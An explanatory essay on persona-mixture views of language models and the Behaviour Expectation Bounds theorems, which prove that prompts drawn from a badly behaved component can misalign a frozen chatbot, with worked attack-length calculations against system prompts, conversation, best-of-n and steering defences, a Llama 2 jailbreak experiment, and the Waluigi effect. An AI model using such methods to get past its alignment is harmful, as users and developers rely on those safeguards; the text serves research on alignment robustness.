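# Fixed and Changing Personas in Formal Arguments That Language Model Alignment Is Fragile

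## What does it mean to call a language model a mixture of personas?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. A program generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the end and running the network again. Developers turn this network into a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of mostly human writing. In post-training, they adjust it further on sample dialogues and ratings of its answers, so that it replies as a helpful, polite character who refuses harmful requests. Alignment is the match between the resulting behaviour and what the developers intended.

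Users find jailbreaks, prompts that make a model behave in ways its developers trained it to avoid. Some long conversations also produce persona drift, a gradual movement away from the model's default character. Several theoretical arguments trace these failures to the nature of language models and conclude that aligned models are fragile in principle. They treat the model as a weighted mixture of characters, or personas, whose weights shift as text arrives. The best known of these arguments are the Behaviour Expectation Bounds theorems, which place limits on alignment for such a mixture, and the "Waluigi effect", the idea that a well-behaved character tends to collapse into its opposite. What such arguments can prove depends heavily on whether the persona behind a text stays the same throughout or can change partway.

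Researchers have used the word "persona" loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's documents in the training text, such as traits, values and style. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because their values stay the same. Persona and situation together predict what that person will write. The Assistant is the default persona that post-training gives a chatbot.

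### Two speakers and their weights

Take a corpus of replies from a help desk with two clerks. Vera is patient and Max is contemptuous. Vera writes 99 replies in every 100, nobody signs anything, and each reply comes from a single clerk from start to finish. A network that predicts this text well has to capture both styles and also how common each one is. The probability of a whole reply x is

P(x) = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(x)

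where Pₖ(x) is the probability that clerk k would write x, and wₖ is the share of replies that clerk k writes. A distribution of this form is a mixture, and each Pₖ is one of its components. The shares 0.99 and 0.01 are the prior weights, the ones that hold before any text appears.

Once there is some text, Bayes' rule gives the posterior weights:

wₖ(x) = wₖ Pₖ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ Pⱼ(x)

Suppose a reply opens by asking whether the customer can read. Vera opens one reply in 500 that way and Max one in 25, so Max is 20 times as likely as Vera to open this way. His weight rises from 1% to 0.01 × 20 / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.20 / 1.19, or about 17%. Vera is still much more likely to be the writer, because she writes far more of the replies. The best prediction of the next sentence is now an average of what the two clerks would write, weighted 83% for Vera and 17% for Max.

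The arithmetic is simpler in log odds, the logarithm of one component's weight divided by the other's. Each sentence then adds a single number, the logarithm of how much likelier that sentence is under Max than under Vera. For a ratio of 20 that number is about 3.0, in natural logarithms. If the rude sentences keep coming at the same strength, Max's position develops like this:

| Rude sentences so far | Log odds, Max against Vera | Max's weight |
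|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 1 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 3 | 4.4 | 99% |

A courteous sentence that is 20 times more likely under Vera subtracts the same 3.0 from the log odds, exactly canceling one rude sentence. As long as a sentence carries the same evidence wherever it appears, the order of sentences in a reply doesn't matter. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on the same sum, prior log odds plus evidence, to model how many examples in a prompt it takes to bring out a given persona.

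In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) give the standard reason to expect a real network to resemble this calculation. The pretraining objective penalises the gap between the network's distribution and the corpus's, so with enough representative data and successful training, the network's distribution approaches the corpus's. If many authors wrote the corpus, its distribution is a mixture over authors, and the network has to approximate that mixture. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue further that a network trained this way necessarily adapts to its context, above all when the source is "non-ergodic", meaning that no single sequence shows the statistics of the whole. The help desk is such a source, since no reply of Vera's, however long, will show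 how Max writes.

The mixture formula alone is a weak claim, because sorting the same corpus by language or genre would give an equally valid mixture. The substantive claims are that the useful components behave like characters and that the network computes something like their weights.

### When the persona itself can change

Now suppose the clerks share one keyboard, and either can take over a half-written reply. Let zₜ stand for whoever writes sentence t. The probability of a reply of n sentences becomes

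P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ w(z₁) P(x₁ | z₁) ∏ₜ₌₂ⁿ A(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) P(xₜ | zₜ)

where the sum runs over every possible sequence of writers z₁, …, zₙ, and A(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) is the probability that the writer of one sentence hands over to the writer of the next. This is a hidden Markov model, the standard model of a hidden state that moves step by step while an observer sees only its outputs. With two personas, A comes down to two switching rates: λ, the chance per sentence that the good persona gives way to the bad one, and μ, the chance of the reverse. Set both to zero and the fixed mixture returns, in the simple case where each clerk's sentences are independent of one another.

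The writer's persona is a latent variable, which affects the text without appearing in it. It stays the same throughout a document in the fixed mixture, but can change at every sentence in the hidden Markov model.

Suppose a text has twenty patient sentences followed by a contemptuous one. In the fixed mixture, one clerk wrote all twenty-one. If each patient sentence was 20 times likelier under Vera, the log odds for Max were about −64.5 before the rude sentence and about −61.5 after it, which is still less than one chance in 10²⁶. Under this model, Vera almost certainly wrote the rude sentence too, and it only slightly changes a reader's estimate of who the writer is. If the clerks can swap, Max may instead have taken over at sentence twenty-one. In that case the writer did change, and the reader has to update the estimate to match. Even if the chance of a swap at each sentence were only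 one in a thousand, this explanation would be far more probable than 10⁻²⁶.

The text looks the same whether the persona is fixed or changes, and the reader's estimate of the persona shifts either way. This makes it easy to mistake "the weight on the bad persona rose" for "the persona turned bad". The weight can rise even if the persona never changes, but a persona can turn bad only in a model that gives switching some probability.

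Under Minder and colleagues' definition, a human speaker's persona persists. The speaker can still change within a document, as can the character an author is voicing, and this happens constantly in ordinary text such as novels, forum threads and interviews. Other hidden variables change even faster. Kang and colleagues define their mixture over "author states", which include emotions and goals as well as identity, and they reweight those states for each utterance according to the context before it. Their formula therefore doesn't specify whether the state behind one turn must match the state behind the next.

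The hidden Markov model is itself a mixture if we count each whole sequence of writers ("Vera for twenty sentences, then Max") as a component with its own prior weight. So observing a changing persona could not refute the claim that a language model is a mixture, but it could refute the stronger claim that the components are personas with stable traits.

Networks can track a changing hidden state, at least on a small scale. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three states. An ideal observer of those sequences never knows the state for certain, so it holds a probability distribution over the three. Plotted as points in a triangle, these distributions form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a flat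 two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional internal activations that closely reproduced this fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern disappeared. The experiment also shows how different a state is from a belief about it, since only three states gave rise to a whole fractal of beliefs. The states were abstract and none were personas, so the result shows only that a network can do this kind of tracking.

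### From documents with a hidden concept to simulated characters

The mixture view was first applied to language models to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used both kinds of latent in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their model of pretraining text, each document has a randomly drawn concept that stays fixed throughout. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, whose state changes as the document goes on. In a short biography, for example, the concept is "biography", and the state moves from name to nationality to occupation.

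A prompt made of separate examples ("Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian") is odd text by this standard, because real biographies do not jump from a nationality to a new name. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the right concept still ends up with nearly all the weight. If each example adds more information about the concept than the odd transitions between examples remove, the average log-likelihood ratio of every rival concept settles at a negative value. The total ratio then keeps falling as examples are added, and the rival's weight goes to zero. The proof thus relies on evidence about a fixed latent accumulating in proportion to the number of examples. In experiments on a small synthetic dataset of the same design, transformers and an older type of network also learned in context.

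Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used authors where Xie and colleagues used concepts. The toy example is an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one list of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article has one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels, and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time.

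That figure is almost exactly the highest accuracy the fixed mixture allows. If each token is one statement and the two lists are equally long with no overlap, an ideal reader errs only when an O-type author happens to take all five statements from a single list. This occurs in one O-type article in 16, or one article in 48 overall, so the best possible accuracy is 97.9%. The network's internal state therefore carried nearly all the available information about who was writing, at least in this toy world.

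Andreas also noted that, unlike a human author, a language model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and information about the "speaker" accumulates with each token. This difference does not affect the output of a perfect fixed mixture, because picking a clerk first and letting that clerk write gives the same distribution of replies as sampling sentence by sentence from the reweighted average.

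In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators", which separated the trained network (the simulator) from the characters that appear in its text (the simulacra). Characters can vanish when the scene changes and others can take their place, so the account effectively describes a changing latent. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, adopted the distinction and illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot settles on nothing in advance and only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of the chatbot's role in the same way, as a set of candidates that narrows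 as the dialogue goes on.

In the fixed-latent picture, the set of candidate characters narrows as each answer rules some out. But Shanahan and colleagues also wrote that the conversation can extend or overwrite the brief character sketch in the chatbot's opening instructions, which changes the role. Unlike narrowing, overwriting can bring back candidates that earlier text had excluded. Shanahan and colleagues didn't have to choose between the two processes because they wanted a vocabulary for describing chatbots, but a proof about jailbreaks has to assume one or the other.

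### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a February 2026 post from the AI company Anthropic, is the most developed version of this view. It credits the idea to Andreas, janus and Shanahan, among others, and aims to name it, discuss the evidence for it and consider its implications for AI development. According to the post, pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas, and with it many hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like (helpful, rude, manipulative). Each post-training example then serves as evidence, adding weight to hypotheses that predict the Assistant would give the trained answer and reducing the weight of those that predict otherwise. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift it further. On this account, a prompt packed with examples of compliance overcomes an Assistant's refusals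 by supplying overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. The prompt changes the belief about which persona the Assistant has, and the personas themselves can stay the same.

The post's most telling evidence for the persona account comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. Models trained to write insecure code without warning the user can turn malicious on unrelated subjects. When the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, this broad effect goes away, although the code is essentially the same. A theory based on what an answer implies about its author predicts this difference, unlike a theory based on copying outputs. One commenter on the post objected that the persona account could also have explained the opposite result, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers and a model trained on it might be expected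 to stay benign. The reply was that the training examples look more malicious than careless. That is a reasonable answer for this dataset, though most of the evidence in the post does consist of explanations after the fact.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers for emotional content score as well on the internal activations of pretrained models as on those of their post-trained versions. This supports the claim that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built, but only for emotion, which is only part of a persona. Minder and colleagues, who build on the same model, describe the Assistant as an assembly of fragments from many speakers. If that is right, "selection" is slightly the wrong word, because Bayes' rule can reweight existing components but cannot make a new one out of their parts.

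Kang and colleagues disagree more sharply. They argue that post-trained models no longer have a simple description as mixtures, because post-training makes the personality part of the hidden state largely independent of the context. They compared pretrained and post-trained versions of seven open models on human dialogue. The pretrained versions predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the post-trained versions predicted their own far better. This shows that post-training narrows the distribution, but not whether the mixture is gone or has put nearly all its weight on one persona. The difference matters for jailbreaks, because a persona with a tiny weight can still regain weight.

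Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach a model new things, such as the syntax for calling software tools. They do not assume that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context, or that the model always stays in character or plays the character well. Whether the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does is, for them, the important open question. The possibilities range from a network that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask to a neutral engine, where every goal in the output belongs to a character.

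One of their own experiments counts against the purest version of the second view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin, where heads would lead to a task the model tends to prefer and tails to one it tends to avoid. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. The preference held across 50 variants, while the pretrained network gave each side roughly even odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. They also expect that much heavier post-training would leave more room for goals outside any persona, though they had not noticed their theory predicting less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*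 (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) calls persona theory an incomplete model of AI behaviour, both now and in the future.

Marks and colleagues place a "router" between their two extremes. This is a simple mechanism, learned in post-training, that selects which persona is writing and can swap one for another. If developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play a well-informed character who lies. Or it might switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character who answers honestly but whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case the persona changes in the middle of a conversation, and a search for a dishonest persona would find none.

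## How does a fixed mixture lead to a proof that aligned models can be prompted into bad behaviour?

The help desk arithmetic contains most of the proof. Max held 1% of the prior weight, and three rude sentences raised his share to 99%. The same reasoning applies if Max stands for everything a developer hopes a chatbot will never write, and his prior weight is as small as training can make it. He starts with a larger deficit in log odds, but the deficit is finite, and every further sentence in his style reduces it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this argument into theorems that they called Behaviour Expectation Bounds (BEB). The theorems concern frozen models, whose parameters stay fixed after training, so only the prompt can affect what they write.

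### Scoring behaviour and splitting the model in two

BEB starts from a scoring function B, which gives every sentence a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness or helpfulness. A rude order to see a doctor at once scores low on politeness and high on helpfulness, while courteous advice to stop trying to quit smoking does the reverse. Wolf and colleagues assume every sentence has a correct score, but acknowledge that real behaviour is harder to grade.

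The quantity of interest is the expected score of the model's next sentence after a prompt s:

B_P(s) = the average of B(x) over next sentences x drawn from P(x | s)

A model that is well aligned on this scale has an expected score close to +1 when there is no prompt. Wolf and colleagues call a model γ-prompt-misalignable, for some negative number γ, if for every ε > 0 some prompt brings the expected score below γ + ε. A prompt can then bring the expected score as close to γ as an attacker likes, or below it.

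Next comes the mixture. Wolf and colleagues picture a language model as a weighted sum over the sources of its training text, some of them toxic and some polite. Anyone can sort those sources into two piles and add up the weights in each, which gives

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is the badly behaved component and P₊ the well-behaved one. The split alone proves nothing, so the theorems put a condition on each of three numbers:

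- α is the prior weight of P₋. It can be as small as you like, but it must be greater than zero.
- β is the least average evidence per sentence that separates P₋ from P₊. Let P₋ write some text, then compare the two components' predictions for the next sentence. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over next sentences that P₋ would write, of the logarithm of how much likelier each one is under P₋ than under P₊. Averaged over the texts that P₋ might have written so far, it must exceed β at every length.
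- γ is a ceiling on the behaviour score of P₋. After any prompt whatsoever, the expected score of P₋ must be at most γ, which is below zero.

The quantity behind β is the one that the help desk example added for each rude sentence, except that it is now an average.

### Theorem 1, step by step

Suppose the model has read a prompt s. By Bayes' rule its prediction for the next sentence x is again an average of the two components, with new weights:

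P(x | s) = W(s) P₋(x | s) + (1 − W(s)) P₊(x | s)

W(s) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · P₊(s)/P₋(s))

Here W(s) is the posterior weight of P₋. The prompt affects it only through the ratio P₊(s)/P₋(s), so an attacker needs text that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊.

The natural place to find such text is P₋ itself. Draw k sentences from it, one after another, and let L(s) be the log-likelihood ratio log(P₋(s)/P₊(s)). The chain rule of probability breaks L into one term per sentence:

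L(s) = Σᵢ log [ P₋(sᵢ | s₁…sᵢ₋₁) / P₊(sᵢ | s₁…sᵢ₋₁) ]

The average of each term over text from P₋ is the KL divergence in the definition of β, so it exceeds β. The average of L therefore exceeds kβ. An average can't be larger than every value it is taken over, so at least one text s* of k sentences has L greater than kβ.

Put s* into the formula for the weight, and what remains for P₊ is tiny:

1 − W(s*) < ((1 − α)/α) · e^(−kβ)

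The right-hand side shrinks exponentially with every added sentence, so the weight of P₋ goes to 1.

It remains to turn weight into behaviour. After s*, the model's expected score is a weighted average of the two components' scores. It differs from the score of P₋ by 1 − W(s*) times the gap between the two scores, and two numbers between −1 and +1 can't be more than 2 apart. Since P₋ never scores above γ,

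B_P(s*) < γ + 2 · ((1 − α)/α) · e^(−kβ)

The second term is smaller than ε once the prompt has

k = (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences, rounded up. This is the length in Theorem 1. The log 4 is slightly generous, since log 2 would already do.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that for models of the LLaMA family, log 1/α might lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α = 24, the bad component makes up about one part in 26 billion of the mixture. With β = 8 and ε = 0.1, the bracket is 24 + 2.3 + 1.4 = 27.7. Dividing by 8 gives about 3.5, so four sentences are enough. The table works through this example, assuming that P₊ always scores +1, that P₋ averages −0.8, and that every sentence supplies exactly 8 units of evidence.

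| Sentences from P₋ in the prompt | Log odds, P₋ against P₊ | Weight of P₋ | Expected score of the next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24 | 1 in 26 billion | 1.00 |
| 1 | −16 | 1 in 9 million | 1.00 |
| 2 | −8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% | −0.80 |

The change is abrupt, so someone who tested this model with two-sentence prompts would see almost nothing wrong, even though those prompts had already removed two-thirds of the deficit. Better training would help little. If a developer made the bad component another 26 billion times rarer, the attacker would need only three more sentences. The theorem would stop applying only if α were 0, which is why Wolf and colleagues conclude that alignment which weakens a behaviour without removing it cannot be safe against adversarial prompts.

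The argument adapts a proof about in-context learning from Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023). An earlier result by Xie and colleagues held only in the limit of infinitely many examples, but *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* gave a finite number that suffices. Its proof required each component of the mixture to treat successive examples as nearly independent. BEB relaxes this requirement, because β already takes into account all the text so far. On this theory, teaching a chatbot a new format with a few examples and prompting it into bad behaviour rely on the same mechanism.

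Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but not that it is easy to find. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues show that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from P₋ will work. This result also assumes that the variance of the accumulated evidence over k sentences stays below kσ², for some σ². A random prompt then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ once it is longer than both (2/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) and 4σ²/(β²δ). In the worked example, with δ = 0.1, the required length is seven sentences if σ is about a third of β, but 40 if σ equals β.

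Another appendix shows that the proof still works if the evidence per sentence fades as the prompt grows, as long as it fades more slowly than one over the prompt's length. If it fades as one over the square root of the length, the prompt needs twelve sentences instead of four. How quickly the evidence fades in real models has to be measured.

The theorem covers only the next sentence, so a model could write one bad sentence and then correct itself. Wolf and colleagues note that using a longer unit, such as the paragraph, would fix this but change the values of α and β. The proof also requires P₋ to remain bad after every possible prompt, which rules out a component that stops being bad after some prompts.

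### Three defences and what they cost an attacker

Developers usually place instructions of their own ahead of anything the user types. Theorem 2 covers this case. Suppose the aligning prefix s₀ is text drawn from P₊. Each sentence of it is evidence for P₊, and the attacker has to cancel that evidence before making any progress. To limit how much there is to cancel, Wolf and colleagues introduce β′, a ceiling on the average evidence that a sentence from P₊ supplies in favour of P₊. They also strengthen the condition on β, which must now hold after any prefix that ends in a badly behaved sentence, and they require every badly behaved sentence to be likelier under P₋ than under P₊. With probability at least 1 − δ, a misaligning prompt then exists of length

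(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

where |s₀| is the number of sentences in the prefix. (The published statement has log 1/δ inside the bracket, but the proof gives log 1/ε.) The second term is the cost of cancelling the prefix, the third allows for an unusually persuasive one, and the final 1 is a badly behaved sentence that starts the attack off.

The prefix matters more here than α does. Wolf and colleagues estimated β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50 for one behaviour. With those values, log 1/α = 24 and δ = 0.1, the attacker needs two sentences without a prefix and 21 against a prefix of ten sentences. Each aligning sentence can shift the log odds against the behaviour by up to 30 on average, which is more than the initial deficit of 24 created by training. The required prompt length still grows only linearly with the prefix, so a long enough prompt can overcome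 any finite prefix.

Theorem 3 turns to conversations, in which the chatbot's own replies join the text that it conditions on. If a user bluntly asks for a racist remark, an aligned model will probably refuse, and the refusal then counts as evidence for P₊. Early in the conversation nearly all the weight is on P₊, so nearly every reply works against the attacker. If there are n replies a₁ to aₙ, the theorem gives a total length for the user's messages of

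(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + Σᵢ [(β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ)] + n

In the proof, each message has to be long enough to cancel the previous reply and remove a share of the original deficit. With the same values as before, five replies of three sentences each raise the total length of the attacker's messages from two sentences to about 51, or roughly ten per message. These lengths are guaranteed to be enough, but a clever attacker might need fewer sentences.

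The same arithmetic makes the misalignment hard to reverse once the weight has shifted, because replies now come mostly from P₋ and each one adds to its weight. The first draft of Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), dated April of that year, included a result that the later version leaves out. It showed that once a prompt has misaligned a model, the model's expected score stays below γ/2 until the conversation has added an amount of text comparable to the misaligning prompt. Earlier text never loses its influence in a fixed mixture, so a short friendly message can't undo a long attack.

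The remaining defence is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer generates n answers, scores them all and shows the user the best one. Theorem 4 puts its cost to the attacker at

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 + log n)

A bad answer reaches the user only if all n candidates come from P₋, which has probability W(s)ⁿ. When W(s) is close to 1, this is about 1 − n(1 − W(s)). The attacker therefore has to shrink the remaining weight of P₊ by a factor of n, which takes log n more evidence. In the worked example with β = 8, the attacker needs five sentences instead of four when 1,000 candidates are screened instead of one.

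This proof has a gap. When all n candidates come from P₋, it treats the winning answer as an ordinary sample from P₋. But the winner is the best of n, and γ limits only the average score of P₋. For example, if P₋ writes a sentence scoring −1 nine times in ten and +1 the rest of the time, its average score is −0.8. The chance that all of 50 candidates from it are bad is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, so the developer would almost always have a good answer to choose. The theorem holds if P₋ produces only bad sentences. Otherwise, best-of-n sampling can protect the user much better than log n suggests, at least when the scoring is accurate.

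All of these defences leave the network itself alone. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, studied one that does not. Steering adds a chosen vector to the network's internal activations while it runs, pushing it towards good behaviour. If B₀ is the expected score without steering and r the strength of the push, they proved that the steered model scores at least

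tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

where λ relates the strength of the push to the resulting change in the final layer, and Δ is the margin by which that change separates the internal representations of good answers from those of bad ones. The proof assumes that it does separate them. For any given prompt, a large enough r brings the score close to +1, so the impossibility result for frozen models no longer applies. The price is that the probability of answering ordinary questions correctly falls, roughly with the square of r when the push is small.

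The guarantee looks less like a way around the proof when it is written in log odds. For a score that takes only the values −1 and +1, the bound means that steering adds a constant 2Δλr to the log odds of a good answer, while each sentence of an attack drawn from P₋ still subtracts about β. If r is fixed, a long enough prompt cancels the gain from steering. The developer can raise r, but the longer the attack the model must withstand, the more helpfulness it loses.

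### Why a rare persona can be an easier target

Theorem 1 uses a mixture of two components, P₋ and P₊, but many jailbreaks of the time told the chatbot to play a particular character. The April 2023 draft has a version of the theorem for this case, with a mixture of many personas. Suppose one persona behaves badly after every prompt, and each new sentence it writes is expected to separate it further from every other persona. Then some prompt makes that persona dominate the mixture. The length required grows with the logarithm of one over the persona's prior weight and shrinks as its β grows. It also grows with the logarithm of the number of personas, since the prompt has to make this one outweigh all the others at once.

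This may explain why asking a model to play a specific villain might work better than asking it to misbehave in general. The simpler two-component formula can illustrate this with invented numbers and ε = 0.1. A vague tendency to misbehave, with log 1/α = 12, differs only slightly from ordinary text, with β = 2, so it takes eight sentences to bring out. A vivid, well-documented villain might be far rarer, with log 1/α = 24, but more distinctive, with β = 8, so it takes only four. Being distinctive matters more than being common because β divides the whole expression, while α enters only through its logarithm. The later version of the paper drops the many-persona theorem and keeps the two-component one.

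### The experiment on Llama 2

Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built a substitute. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, on statements expressing one undesirable trait. They took the statements from a published collection that has 500 desirable and 500 undesirable examples for each of more than 100 behaviours. The main results are for "agreeableness", with "anti-immigration" as a second case.

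They first estimated how far apart a good and a bad component might be, using the fine-tuned copy as P₋ and the original chatbot as P₊. They had the copy write prompts of various lengths and continue each one 64 times, then averaged the log of the ratio between each continuation's probability under the copy and under the original. For agreeableness, this gap stayed above 20 at every prompt length, which gave β = 20. The upper limit gave β′ = 30, and the spread gave σ² = 50. For anti-immigration, β was about half as large. In a further test that began with neutral text, the two models differed less until one badly behaved sentence brought the gap back to about 20, as Theorems 2 and 3 require.

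The second measurement treated the chatbot as the whole mixture. If the mixture formula holds, then after k sentences of a suitable prompt from P₋ the divergence between P₋ and the full model is less than

log(1 + e^(log 1/α − βk))

This curve starts near log 1/α, drops by about β per sentence and levels off close to zero once k passes (log 1/α)/β. Wolf and colleagues fitted a straight line to the first three sentences and got 3 for this ratio. To check the behaviour directly, they generated ten prompts from the fine-tuned copy, took 32 replies from the chatbot after each sentence of each prompt, and labelled every reply by hand as good or bad, judging by its first sentence. The replies either showed the bad trait or tried to avoid it. All of them were good after one sentence, but the chatbot lost its alignment after about three, close to the fitted ratio. Its default aligning prompt delayed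 the change by about one sentence.

The agreement is encouraging for the theory, and the formula predicts a mixture of two kinds of reply near the crossing point. But a model that imitates the text it has just read would also become more like the fine-tuned copy as it read more of the copy's text. The result doesn't distinguish this imitation from a persona that was present all along and gained weight.

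There is also a tension between the two measurements, which an appendix explains. Wolf and colleagues made two kinds of fine-tuned copy. One wrote its statements on separate lines, and the other separated them with the markers that chat models use to set off a user's turn. Prompts from the first kind did not misalign the chatbot, so they could use the chatbot as P₊ when estimating β. Prompts from the second kind misaligned it in about three sentences. The same chatbot therefore represented the good component alone in one measurement and the full mixture in the other, depending on the separator. Theorem 1 allows this, because the two copies are different distributions and can have different prior weights. But the prompts' effect depended heavily on their format as well as their content, and a component defined by its bad behaviour does not capture that.

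Wolf and colleagues offer further support for splitting the model into a good and a bad distribution. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and these classifiers told desirable from undesirable statements with about 95% accuracy on average across 100 behaviours. This shows that the networks represent the difference, but a network could do that without its output being a weighted sum of the two distributions.

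### Does training on human feedback raise β?

BEB mainly addresses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of post-training that relies on people's ratings of answers. RLHF presumably lowers α. In the April 2023 draft, Wolf and colleagues conjectured that it also has the unwelcome effect of increasing β.

The argument is that a network has to tell good sentences from bad ones to favour the good ones, so RLHF should sharpen that distinction inside the network. The pretrained model may treat a bad sentence as good, meaning that P₊ gives it a higher probability than P₋ does. The sentence's contribution to the KL divergence, P₋ times log(P₋/P₊), is then negative. If training corrects the mistake, P₋ gives the sentence a higher probability than P₊ does, and the contribution becomes positive. Enough of these corrections increase the KL divergence between the two components.

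The argument covers only the sentences whose classification improves. Probabilities must sum to one, so when P₋ assigns more probability to some sentences, it must assign less to others, and the contributions of those others may fall. Wolf and colleagues call the claim an open conjecture, which seems right.

If it holds, training has two opposing effects on the prompt length in Theorem 1, since a smaller α lengthens the required prompt and a larger β shortens it. When ε contributes little to the sum, the prompt gets shorter if β grows by a larger factor than log 1/α does. Suppose a pretrained model has α = 1/100 and β = 1.5. With ε = 0.1, Theorem 1 gives a prompt of six sentences. Suppose training then produces the model in the table above, with α at one in 26 billion and β = 8. The bad component is about 260 million times rarer, but four sentences are enough.

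The evidence for the conjecture comes from repeating the Llama 2 experiment on the pretrained model. On both behaviours, the fitted β was between 1 and 2, about five times smaller than for the chatbot. The prompts also differed, which weakens the comparison. Turn markers mean nothing to a pretrained network, so Wolf and colleagues used the separate-line prompts for it and the chat-format prompts for the chatbot. The fitting method may also account for some of the gap. A divergence can't fall by more than its starting value, so a model that begins close to P₋ will show a gentle slope even if the true β is large.

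The chatbot was also no easier to misalign than the pretrained model. After one sentence, the pretrained model was already giving bad replies, while the chatbot's were all still good. This would be consistent with the conjecture if α had fallen enough to outweigh the rise in β, but the experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that RLHF makes models more susceptible to adversarial prompts. Wolf and colleagues also suggested that a rise in β might explain why Perez and colleagues (2022) found that some undesirable behaviours became more common with more RLHF. That explanation is weak because β matters only once a prompt has supplied some evidence, and a model that gives worse answers to plain questions looks more like one whose α has risen.

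Later evidence suggests a simpler picture, in which α falls and the rest of the mixture stays roughly as it was. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that tuning had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour but had not reduced how readily examples in the prompt brought it back.

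## Does a good character tend to collapse into its opposite?

BEB needs an adversary who picks text that moves weight onto the bad component. In March 2023, a month before the first draft of the theorems, Nardo (2023) reached a more alarming conclusion without an adversary. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on the forum LessWrong, Nardo argued that building a good chatbot also makes its opposite easier to elicit, and that a long enough conversation will bring that opposite out. The name comes from Nintendo's Waluigi, the scheming counterpart of the good-natured Luigi. A luigi is the well-behaved character that the developers intended, and a waluigi is a character with the opposite traits that may be posing as the luigi.

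The post makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that training a model to have some property makes the exact opposite easier to elicit. The second is that a chatbot that starts as a mixture of luigi and waluigi will eventually settle on the waluigi.

### Why a luigi might come with a waluigi

In Nardo's example, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees a little too warmly, adding a jab at France. A reader who met this dialogue on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants but lives under a tyranny that controls what people eat, though he may simply dislike them. A language model has to give some weight to both readings, so its Bob is a mixture of a sincere croissant-hater and a secret rebel.

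Nardo gave three reasons to expect this in general, which he described as three versions of the same explanation. One is that rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum with a rule against discussing pink elephants probably has members who want to discuss them, and a model trained on forums will have learned this pattern. The same reasoning explains why extravagant praise in a prompt can backfire. A character with an IQ of 9,000 almost certainly comes from bad fiction, where geniuses make silly mistakes to serve the plot. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, because that sentence is as open to doubt as the rest of the text.

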